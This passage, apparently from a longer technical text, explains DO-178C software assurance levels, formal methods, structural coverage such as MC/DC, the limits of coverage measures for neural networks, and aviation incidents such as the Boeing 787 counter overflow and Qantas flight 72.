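A team developing Level A software must meet 71 objectives. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), counts 69 for Level B, 63 for Level C and 26 for Level D. The figure for Level C should probably be 62, because Holloway and Graydon later identified seven objectives that apply at Level B but not at Level C.

| Level | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
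|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | High-level requirements, tests against them, control of versions and changes |
| C | 62 | Checks of low-level requirements, architecture and source code; tests against low-level requirements; a first measure of code coverage |
| B | 69 | Three checks of suitability for the target computer, three of verifiability, a stricter coverage measure; more independence |
| A | 71 | The strictest coverage measure; checks of compiled code that does not trace to the source; more independence |

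The largest step in required verification is between Levels D and C. At Level D, a team must show that its high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. It must also test the executable against those high-level requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs. But it does not have to verify the low-level requirements or the source code, measure code coverage, or show that the algorithms are accurate. If the warning system were Level D, nobody would have to review how it handles the jump at north. A tester might still find the mistake by choosing headings of 359° and 001°.

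The levels also differ in how much *independence* they require, meaning that someone other than an item's author verifies it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) says the purpose is to reduce bias. A programmer who forgot that headings start again at north may well forget it when writing the tests. In Holloway and Graydon's list, Level B adds independence for thirteen verification objectives. These include whether the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and whether both the source code and the executable comply with the low-level requirements.

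The same six objectives for configuration management, which is the control of versions and changes, apply from Level D to Level A, although fewer documents need the strictest control at the lower levels. Without configuration management, a team could not be sure that the program it tested is the one on the aircraft.

### Replacing some reviews and tests with proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. For example, it can show that the function never returns a difference above 180° for any two valid headings. Brown and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests generally cannot verify a requirement that something must always or never happen, but a proof may be able to.

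RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, describes how developers can use such proofs. Before its publication, a manufacturer that wanted to replace tests with proofs had to justify this to the regulator as an alternative method. According to NASA's summary of *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, this is no longer necessary.

A *formal method*, in this sense, is a formal analysis of a formal model. The model can be a set of requirements, a design or the code itself, as long as its notation has an exact mathematical meaning. The analysis can take three forms. In theorem proving, a person or a program builds a proof step by step. In model checking, a program explores every state the model can reach and gives an example if it finds a state that violates a required property. In abstract interpretation, a program analyzes the code for whole ranges of values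 at once, such as every height between 0 and 500 feet, and may report an error that cannot occur rather than miss a real one.

Brown and colleagues, who worked on the supplement while it was still in draft, list three conditions. The notation must have a precise meaning. The method must be *sound*, meaning it never classifies a property as true when it might be false. The developers must state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. For example, a proof that the warning system handles all headings from 0° to 359° does not cover a sensor that sends 400°.

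Someone must also check, by review or analysis, that the mathematical statement matches the original requirement in English, because a proof of the wrong statement doesn't show that the software meets the requirement. If the proof is about source code, the developers must also show that the property still holds for the compiled code that runs on the aircraft. They generally have to *qualify* the tool that produces the proof, that is, show that it is dependable. When NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* began in 2014, developers had rarely done this for formal methods tools.

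Developers who meet these conditions can use proof instead of review to show, for example, that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones or that two requirements do not conflict. They can also use proof to replace some tests of the executable. They cannot prove that a requirement the team added on its own initiative has a good reason to exist, so a person still has to review that requirement. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying the executable.

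Measuring how much code the tests ran makes little sense where a proof has replaced the tests. According to Moy and Ledinot, developers must instead verify each requirement completely, including the assumptions behind the proof, and show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. They must also rule out unintended data flows and look for code that serves no requirement. Formal methods cannot find every missing requirement, so some of this work remains manual.

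Airbus has used proof in place of some tests of individual components in critical software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a condition on a function's inputs and outputs, a programmer writes the function, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the condition. Airbus still tests the assembled software, because it writes the high-level requirements in ordinary language. Moy and Ledinot report that proof took less effort overall than testing the components, mainly because engineers can easily repeat it after a change.

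Dassault tried proof on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets, in program units of about 50,000 lines. It wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could break any of several hundred internal assumptions, most of them numerical limits. Testing for this would have been expensive and inconclusive, so engineers had previously argued each case by hand. Dassault proved about 85% of the assumptions by abstract interpretation and the rest by theorem proving. The analysis took one person about a month to set up and then saved about a month on each new release.

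The software in these examples has exact requirements for each function. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to another such system, which guides an aircraft in flight. In each case, the engineers could write down what the program should do before trying to prove that it does so.

### The argument behind the objectives

In the Explicate '78 project, Holloway and Graydon tried to write out DO-178C's unstated argument for why meeting its objectives should be enough. They kept to the wording of the guidance and its official supporting material, speculated as little as possible, and postponed judging the argument until they had written it down.

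For each level, the argument's main conclusion is that the software "performs its intended function at acceptable level of safety". The supporting claims at Level D are that the high-level requirements satisfactorily *refine* the system requirements and that the executable satisfactorily refines the high-level requirements. A satisfactory refinement adds detail without losing or changing anything important. If both claims are true, the program meets the system requirements.

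A second argument, about confidence, gives reasons to trust the evidence for the main argument. At Level D, these reasons are that the team planned its work properly, checked its own verification, controlled versions and changes, had adequate quality assurance, and kept the regulator informed. From Level C upwards, they also include the checks of low-level requirements and source code. In Holloway's preliminary count for Level A, 21 objectives belonged to the main argument, 36 to the confidence argument, and 14 only supplied context.

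Level A adds to Level B only in the argument about confidence. A Level A team makes the same claims about its program as a Level B team but must give stronger grounds for believing them. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's view that good practice is evidence that a program may be fault-free, but it does not quantify the difference in confidence between the two levels.

Holloway and Graydon stress that the main argument's step from correctness to safety is justified only if the system requirements include everything needed for safety. The invented warning system does not meet this condition. In a crosswind, pilots point the nose into the wind to stay on course. At 140 knots, a 30-knot crosswind requires an angle of about 12°, so the system would sound an alert on a good approach. The software team could meet all 71 objectives without correcting this, because the mistake is in the system requirement,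 which compares the runway's direction with the aircraft's heading instead of its path over the ground.

The system-level safety assessment is responsible for catching such mistakes. If it wrongly assigns Level D to a program that could destroy the aircraft, the software team will do far too little checking. Holloway and Graydon think critics who say DO-178C confuses correctness with safety often overlook this separate process. They also ask whether the separation can last as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely integrated with the rest of the aircraft.

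Holloway and Graydon had more trouble finding the *warrants*, the reasons why a set of objectives is enough to support a conclusion. For example, a Level D team shows that its high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement by showing that they are compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable. The guidance doesn't explain why those properties suffice at Level D, or why Level C needs three more. Holloway and Graydon could write only that these properties are sufficient for Level D software, which restates the conclusion.

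The committee behind DO-178C tried to write a full rationale for it. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and even more about why each objective applied at a particular level. Holloway and Graydon suspect this disagreement helps explain why manufacturers find that different assessors ask for different things. They also found that no objective directly requires anyone to show that the software requirements are complete, even though the evidence is supposed to be complete.

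They thought the argument seemed generally adequate in the abstract. They could not say whether the objectives at any one level were enough, because that depends on each project's requirements and test results.

### No measured link to a failure rate

The missing warrants make Rushby's conundrum harder to resolve. Connecting the objectives with a target such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour requires knowing how many dangerous errors each kind of check removes and how often the remaining ones would cause a failure. Holloway and Graydon chose not to quantify the objectives' effectiveness because they would have had to guess. In 2001, Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that nobody had managed to define objective test measures of software quality.

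Critics have proposed changes, and *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes one proposal, which Thomas made in response to a report from the US National Research Council. Thomas considers it infeasible to give software the same level of assurance as hardware. He wants developers to make explicit claims about their software's properties and support them with evidence at a practical and useful level. This would make the reasoning easier to examine, but would not by itself provide a failure rate.

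In 2012, Holloway called the evidence for DO-178C's success "quite strong", since nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. He added that software had also prevented accidents, notably through systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Moy and Ledinot made a narrower claim in 2013, that no deaths since 1992 had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. This excludes accidents in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement.

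A good record is evidence that the whole practice works, including the safety assessment, the backup systems, the pilots and the regulators' scrutiny. It does not show how much any one objective contributes, because aircraft manufacturers do not omit objectives at random and compare the results. Holloway concedes that it is hard to predict whether past success will continue without knowing the reasons for it. This problem is greatest for a team that wants to train a component instead of writing detailed requirements for it, since nobody can calculate from the record how much protection those requirements gave.

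## Traceability and coverage as checks for behaviour nobody specified

Developers use requirements to decide what to test and to judge what should not be in a program. Code that serves no requirement may be a harmless leftover, or it may do something in flight that nobody has considered. Under DO-178C, developers can look for such code using *traceability* (the recorded links between requirements, code and tests) and *structural coverage* (the measure of how much code the tests exercised).

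### Requirements that the software team adds

A reviewer can follow the links from requirements down to code to see whether the programmers left anything out, and from code back up to requirements to find code that no requirement calls for. This is harder when a software requirement doesn't come from a system requirement. Software engineers write such requirements to settle details that the system requirements leave open, such as the warning system's rule about five consecutive readings.

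DO-178C calls such a rule a *derived requirement*, meaning one that does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement or that specifies behaviour beyond one. The engineers must write it down, justify it and report it to the safety assessors. The justification here is that a single bad reading should not set off the alert. The assessors might see a danger that the software team missed. For example, if a faulty sensor drops every fifth reading, the program never receives five good ones in a row, and the alert never sounds.

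If the team does not write the rule down, Hayhurst and colleagues explain, there will probably be no test for it.

### Code that the tests do not reach

Structural coverage can reveal some of these missing requirements and tests. The team runs its requirements-based tests while a tool records which code runs. The team must explain any code that did not run, and DO-178C gives four possible explanations.

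| Explanation | Example in the warning system | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | No test simulates a failed height sensor | Adds the test |
| Missing or inadequate requirement | A programmer silenced the alert for two seconds after the landing gear moves, and nobody recorded it | Corrects the requirements and tests the behaviour |
| Extraneous code, including dead code | Code for a height sensor that the aircraft no longer has | Removes it and analyses whether anything needs checking again |
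| Deactivated code | Code for an optional display that this airline did not buy | Shows that it cannot run by accident, or tests it in the configuration that uses it |

*Extraneous code* is code that traces to no requirement. *Dead code* is extraneous code that exists because of a development mistake and cannot run in any configuration of the aircraft's computer. *Deactivated code* traces to a requirement but is designed either never to run on current aircraft or to run only with certain options. Extraneous code may stay in the source only if analysis shows that the executable does not contain it and the team has procedures to keep it out of later versions.

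The official reasoning, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, combines two kinds of evidence. Tests written from the requirements show that the intended functions work, and coverage shows that those tests reached all the code. Together they give more confidence, though not certainty, that the program has no unintended functions. Code counts as exercised only if it ran and someone compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to.

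A tester cannot guarantee full coverage in advance, because programmers can implement the same requirement in different ways. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of software that monitors a stop light. One programmer might set "red is on" when the red lamp is lit, and another when neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. The second version needs tests involving the yellow lamp, which a tester who has seen only the requirement may not think of.

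When coverage reveals a gap, any new test must still come from a requirement. The 1985 edition of DO-178 called for tests based on the structure of the code, but later editions dropped them. Holloway remarks that people who say they have to do "MC/DC testing" are either speaking loosely or do not know what they are talking about, since MC/DC measures tests that already exist.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

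DO-178C uses three main measures of structural coverage. To compare them, suppose the warning program contains this line:

if height < 500 **and** difference > 10 then sound the alert

The whole expression between "if" and "then" is a *decision*. It contains two *conditions*, one about height and one about the heading difference.

| Measure | Required at | What the tests must do | Enough for this line |
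|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | C, B, A | Run every statement | 400 ft and 20° |
| Decision coverage | B, A | Also make every decision come out both true and false | 400 ft and 20°; 600 ft and 5° |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | A | Also show that each condition can by itself change the outcome | 400 ft and 20°; 600 ft and 20°; 400 ft and 5° |

Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". The one test for statement coverage and the two tests for decision coverage still pass. The tests for MC/DC expose the mistake, because the program sounds an alert at 600 feet when it should stay silent.

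A slightly longer decision shows how MC/DC saves work. Suppose the alert should also sound whenever a pilot presses a test button, so that the decision becomes (A and B) or C. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: below 500 ft | B: more than 10° off | C: button pressed | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
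| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

Only A differs between TTF and FTF, and the outcome differs too, so A independently affects the outcome. The same is true of B between TTF and TFF, and of C between TFF and TFT.

In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. Testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions that long are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in Level A software from five airborne units, in which about 81% of the expressions had a single condition and two expressions had 36 or more.

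According to Holloway, the committee wanted Level A tests to explore every logical expression fully, but accepted that trying all combinations was impractical. As a compromise, it adopted MC/DC, an approach borrowed from hardware logic testing that three aircraft programmes had already applied to software. For the lower levels, the official rationale is little more than a statement that the committee considered the chosen measure sufficient.

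Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report a 1999 industry survey in which 74% of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. But they also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson in which the tests added to achieve MC/DC found important errors and did not cost much more than achieving lower levels of coverage.

### Mistakes that survive full coverage

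The four tests in the table can miss a misplaced bracket. If the programmer writes A and (B or C), the program gives the right answer in all four tests, and they achieve full MC/DC on the wrong code. But the test button works only below 500 feet. A tester would notice this only by pressing the button above that height, which MC/DC does not require.

Tests that achieve MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in the code. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, a program should check whether a value is at most 5,000. Tests with −30,000 and 30,000 achieve MC/DC, yet they would still pass if the programmer had typed 500 instead. Tests close to 5,000 would catch this error, but MC/DC does not require them.

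Coverage also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. The same three tests can achieve MC/DC on two short statements but not on one longer statement with the same meaning. The compiler can also turn one source statement into several machine instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an estimate that tests covering every statement of some logic-heavy source code may cover 75% or less of the compiled statements.

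The most serious limit of coverage is that it measures only code that exists. The faulty heading program has no branches, so any single test covers it completely, even though the line that should handle the jump at north is missing. A test written from a requirement that describes the jump will expose the fault. Without that requirement, there may be no code for the jump and no test that checks for it. The warning system that overlooks crosswinds could therefore reach 100% MC/DC and still sound false alerts.

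### One input can cover a network's code

A neural network has plenty of behaviour that nobody specified, but its inference program contains hardly any code in which coverage could reveal it. For a layer of the kind introduced earlier, the program looks roughly like this:

```
for each neuron j:
    total = b[j]
    for each input i:
        total = total + W[i][j] * x[i]
    if total > 0 then y[j] = total
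    else y[j] = 0
```

A *neuron* is the unit that computes one of the layer's outputs. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use an example with two inputs and three neurons, in which every *b* is zero. Here it is with the input (0, 1):

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first input | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Weight on the second input | 1 | −2 | 1 |
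| Total | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This one input runs every statement. The decision "total > 0" is true for neuron 1 and false for neuron 2, both loops start and finish, and no decision has more than one condition. The coverage tool therefore reports 100% statement, decision and MC/DC coverage. But the input's first value is zero, so the three weights that multiply it have no effect. Changing one of them from 4 to 4,000 would leave the test's outputs and coverage the same.

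A larger network mostly repeats these few lines with more numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, measured code coverage on fifteen networks for tasks such as recognising digits, steering a car and detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of each network's code.

In a hand-written program, different behaviour usually means a different path through the code, so tests that cover the branches also sample the behaviour. In a neural network, a path is a pattern of which neurons are on and which are off. A network with *n* such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and Sun and colleagues reject a criterion requiring a test of each one as computationally intractable. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) concludes that ordinary coverage is too easy to achieve on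 a network and cannot detect unintended behaviour or missing requirements.

DO-178C requires structural coverage only from Level C upwards, whether people wrote the component or trained it. Cofer therefore suggests treating a low-criticality network, such as one at Level D, as a black box and testing it against its requirements.

### Why a weight traces to no requirement

A reviewer can trace the 500 in the warning program to a particular requirement. The 4 in the small network can't be traced this way, because training adjusted all the weights together and nobody chose any one of them to make the network do a particular thing.

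The value of a single weight is also partly arbitrary. Doubling both weights into neuron 1 and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's results exactly the same. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, has no effect either. Two networks can therefore behave identically even though their weights at the same position differ.

A team could still link every weight to the requirement "the box must enclose the runway". The record would then be complete, but it would not help anyone find unintended functions. Suppose the network also draws boxes around motorways. In a conventional program, a reviewer might find the code that handles motorways, see that it serves no requirement and have it removed. In the network, the same weights may respond to both motorways and runways, and all of them are linked to the runway requirement.

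In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe attributes the problem to the lack of an "actionable" specification, one precise enough for engineers to also deduce what the system must not do. For a network that recognises birds, the only specification may be gigabytes of example pictures. Goodloe argues that without an actionable specification or a good coverage measure, nobody can test that the system has no unintended behaviour. Where engineers already know how to build a function conventionally, as with collision avoidance, they can write such a specification and check the network against it.

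### Weights as parameter data

DO-178C does have a category for numbers that a program loads from a separate file. A *parameter data item* is a set of data, such as a database or configuration table, that influences the software's behaviour without changing the executable code and that the team manages as its own item. The warning system might load a table of every runway's direction, so that the airline can add an airport without a new program.

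Weights seem to fit this definition, and treating them this way would solve some practical problems. The requirements would specify the number of weights, their layout in the file and their allowed range. The team would test that the inference program handles every valid file correctly and rejects a damaged one. The team would also give each set of weights a version number to record which set is on which aircraft. After retraining, the team might not need to verify the inference program again.

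However, DO-178C also expects the team to check that every element in the file has the correct value. An engineer can check each direction in the runway table against a published chart, but there is no such reference for a network's weights. The team can compare the file on the aircraft bit by bit with the file that came out of training, which only shows that the file was copied correctly.

Another obstacle is that DO-178C lets a team verify the data separately from the program only if the team can verify all the behaviour that results from the data. This is a small task for a table of runway directions, but nearly all of a network's behaviour results from its data, so meeting the condition amounts to verifying the network. If the team cannot do that, it must verify the program and the data together, which is no easier.

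In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the autonomous-flight company Xwing propose tracking requirements, data, software, training process and test results together. A reviewer could then find out which images and settings produced a given set of weights. This record is valuable when something goes wrong, but it does not explain what each weight does.

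### Coverage measures made for networks

In 2017, *DeepXplore* proposed replacing code coverage with *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated no more than about 33% of the neurons in any of the networks, so neuron coverage could still rise after code coverage was complete. Pei and colleagues found that two images of different digits had fewer active neurons in common than two images of the same digit (46 compared with 74, out of about 84 active neurons per image). They took this as a sign that neurons correspond roughly to rules the network has learned, and that activating more neurons tests more rules.

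But neuron coverage can also be easy to achieve. In the small example with a threshold of zero, the input (0, 1) activates neurons 1 and 3, and (0, −1) activates neuron 2. These two inputs give 100% neuron coverage, although the weights on the first input still have no effect on any result. On digit-recognition networks, *DeepXplore* could reach full coverage from nine starting images in under eight seconds, excluding some layers whose neurons were hard to activate.

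Sun and colleagues proposed criteria closer to MC/DC. Their main criterion, *sign-sign coverage*, applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. To cover a pair, a tester needs two inputs such that, when one replaces the other, the first neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the second neuron switches too. This is meant to show that the first neuron independently affects the second.

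The resemblance to MC/DC is weaker than it looks, because a neuron can stay "on" while its value changes a great deal. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, neuron 1 switches off and a neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14. But neuron 2, which counts as unchanged, goes from 0 to 2, and its connection to the later neuron has a weight of −7, so it accounts for the entire −14. If neuron 2 stayed at 0, the later neuron would end at 0, which does not count as a switch. Sun and colleagues recognised that signs alone do not capture a network's behaviour and added three criteria that also consider changes in value.

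They tried the criteria on ten small networks that each recognised at least 97% of handwritten digits correctly. Their program generated tests that reached 87% to 100% sign-sign coverage. Of the resulting test pairs, 6% to 19% were *adversarial examples*, nearly identical images that the network labelled differently. The tests found errors, but because the program searched for pairs of images as close together as possible, the experiment could not separate the benefit of coverage from the benefit of that search.

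*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short 2019 conference paper, made this objection to the whole field. It found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the space that such criteria divide up, while natural images were very sparse there. It concluded that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples, not from high coverage.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

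In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether sets of test images with higher neuron coverage also cause more failures. They used eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car, and two standard algorithms that alter images slightly to make a network fail. They added a reward to these algorithms for activating more neurons and varied its strength, which produced 2,095 sets of test images with different levels of neuron coverage.

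Combining eight networks, two algorithms and four activation thresholds gave 64 comparisons. Neuron coverage correlated strongly and positively with the failure rate in only two of them, and negatively in 33. Images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. In one set of digits, the extra activation pushed 45% of the network's answers towards the digit 8, because images of an 8 already activate many neurons.

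These results are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but they have limits, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless. Rewarding the activation of neurons competes with the search for failures. As the weight of that reward rose from zero to the maximum, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%, so some of the negative correlation may come from the method. The failures were also all responses to deliberately altered images. A runway detector is more likely to encounter low sun or an unusual runway, and the experiment did not measure whether coverage helps to find such failures.

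The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists coverage criteria that researchers introduced between 2017 and 2024. Some count paths through several layers, and others measure how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. NLC, one of the most prominent, adds up the variances and covariances of the neurons in each layer, so more varied activity gives a higher score.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Adding tests can lower its score, which is based on variance. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. The inventors of NLC had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result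 depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team could never claim full coverage.

Ren, Song and colleagues examined seven coverage measures, including NLC, on language models such as BERT and Llama-2 in *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026). They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added either altered inputs that made the model fail or similarly altered inputs that it still got right. If coverage responds to faults, the failing inputs should have raised it much more. On average they raised it by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones did, so nearly all the increase came from the inputs being new.

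Some coverage measures were already close to 100% before any failures were added, so they had little room to rise. Using coverage to guide the search for failures produced 4.56% more of them. The measures were better at reflecting variety, and rose as expected with more diverse inputs in 26 of 33 configurations. These results come from language models rather than runway detectors, but they agree with the earlier work on images.

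Even a measure that predicted faults well would not do everything that structural coverage does for hand-written code. When a line of code does not run in testing, the team can read it, work out its purpose and choose among the four explanations in DO-178C. They usually cannot do this for a neuron that does not activate, because no requirement defines what it should do. Removing the neuron would not change any test result so far, but it might be the one that recognises runways in snow.

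Measuring coverage of the inputs has given more promising results. Kim and colleagues report that *input domain coverage*, which does not use the network's neurons, correlates strongly with fault detection. A separate model reduces each test input to a short list of features, and the measure is how many combinations of those features the tests include. A team testing a runway detector could use it to check whether the test images include enough of the combinations of light, weather and terrain in the operational design domain.

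## What accidents and service records show about DO-178C

Nobody can calculate how much protection DO-178C's checks give, so its defenders often cite the service record of approved software. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, writes that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe and that nobody has traced a serious incident to faulty software. This goes further than the claims by Holloway and by Moy and Ledinot, which concerned only deaths. Rushby adds that some incidents came from faulty requirements for systems that use software, but he places those outside DO-178C's scope.

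Whether the record is as good as Rushby suggests therefore depends on how one distinguishes faulty software from faulty requirements. Five well-known cases show how hard this distinction can be to make.

### A counter that overflowed after 248 days

Four main control units manage the engine generators on the Boeing 787. In spring 2015 the FAA issued an urgent order about these units (Federal Register, 2015). After 248 days of continuous power, a software counter in each unit overflowed, meaning it passed the largest number it could hold, and the unit went into a failsafe mode. If all four units had started up together, they would enter this mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. The pilots could then lose control.

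The generators probably stopped because a counter reached its limit. A counter that advances a hundred times a second reaches 2³¹, the limit of a common format for whole numbers, after just over 248 days. This looks like a coding error, because nobody would have asked for the generators to stop after eight months.

Under DO-178C, source code reviewers are supposed to look for arithmetic overflow, and robustness tests should cover it in time-dependent functions. A tester can start the counter just below its limit instead of waiting 248 days. Structural coverage would not have revealed the error, because the line that advances the counter runs in every test.

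Boeing found the fault in a laboratory test after the aircraft had entered service. The FAA first ordered airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required corrected software.

### A failed sensor that came back into use

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing away from Perth, Western Australia, pitched up on its own. Its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots and the stall warning went off. The pilots disconnected the autopilot, flew back and landed, and nobody was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explained the cause in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007).

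The aircraft's computers relied on a unit with six accelerometers. Accelerometer 5 had failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers report zero, but this one reported high values, and the software stopped using it. The aircraft's maintenance computer stored a record of the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when the unit restarted. When accelerometer 6 failed four years later, the software excluded it and started using accelerometer 5 again.

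The unit's designers meant it to use data only from working sensors, but the software did not ensure this. The ATSB found that the certification tests covered only the original requirements, and none reproduced a high-value failure followed by a restart and a second failure. The ATSB later cited the case as an example of a problem with software requirements. The detailed requirements seem not to have fully captured the system's purpose. A reviewer might have caught the mistake by asking what data the software keeps after a restart, and model checking might have found the sequence of events that exposed it.

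This is a problem for Rushby's claim, because the ATSB classed the upset as a serious incident. DO-178C covers the step from system requirements to detailed software requirements, so it applies to errors made there. A point in the standard's favour is that the developers had followed the 1985 edition, DO-178A, although their work was also consistent with changes then being made for revision B.

The error had been in the software from the start, but version 03 happened to suppress its effect. Version 04, released in December 1998, exposed it again through changes meant to make repairs easier. A unit that keeps working after a part fails can also hide a mistake for years. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a NASA paper, uses this upset as its example.

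The upset was less severe because the flight computer compared some of the unit's data with data from a backup. Boeing had kept this comparison even though analysis and tests during development had indicated that the errors it guarded against could not occur.

### Software that met its requirements

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72, twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the first movement threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

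The A330's flight-control computers push the nose down if the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, gets too high. Three units each supplied a value for this angle, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. They had rules for dealing with a wrong value from either of those:

1. If a value strayed too far from the middle one of the three, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
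2. If it stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds were over, they took whatever the first two units were sending at that instant, without comparing it with the third.

These rules worked for a single brief error and for a permanent one. But on flight 72, the first unit sent repeated spikes. One spike started the 1.2-second period but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit, and another was present when the period ended. The computers averaged a false 50.6° with a true 2.3°, which gave about 26°, and moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down. For nearly two seconds, the pilot's stick had no effect on pitch.

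The ATSB found that the computers had followed their designed logic. Airbus had written the functional requirements in a formal language, which let it generate much of the code automatically. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and different teams produced the software for each channel. But both teams worked from the same specification, so using separate teams could not remove a mistake in the specification.

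Airbus introduced the mistake while correcting a different weakness. It had first reused the smaller A320's rules, which had no 1.2-second period. A test flight in December 1991 exposed the weakness in those rules, and Airbus added the period when it redesigned them. Its safety analysts correctly identified the danger of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as hazardous. But the only cause they found was two units being wrong at once, with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's analysis of how its unit could fail did not include repeated spikes either.

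A more complete failure analysis or a robustness test with repeated spikes might have caught the mistake. DO-178B, which was published after the design was finished, called for testers to work out how incoming data could fail. The ATSB points out that the document did not specify which kinds of failure to consider.

The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with only this one case, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB concluded that this was within the 10⁻⁷ per hour permitted for a hazardous failure. One event is weak evidence about a rate, though, and the 95% upper bound of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ is above that limit. Airbus had aimed for 10⁻⁹ per hour.

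The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a function called MCAS, which moves the tailplane to push the nose down at high angles of attack, acted on false readings from a single sensor. It repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, so the software was behaving as its requirements specified.

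In its safety assessment, Boeing had classed an unintended activation as major, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator trials had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Because Boeing had not classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not require it to add a second sensor. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft should have revealed these problems, since checking the code against its requirements could not have done so.

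### The A320 recall

The fifth case is harder to classify. An Airbus A320 briefly pitched down by itself while the autopilot was engaged. *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, in the aviation magazine Scramble, identifies the flight as JetBlue's from Cancun to Newark on 30 October 2025. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need, and asked airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

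Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computer, which controls the elevators and ailerons. EASA (2026) describes its malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", but warns that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers the same event. EASA banned version L104 and required L103+ instead. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

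Radiation can change a stored number even if the program is correct. If L104 was required to detect or repair such corruption and failed to, its code was wrong. If the earlier version gave protection that no requirement mentioned, the developers could have removed it without violating any requirement. Ordinary ground tests would miss the problem in either case unless the testers deliberately corrupted the data.

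### Coding errors and requirement errors

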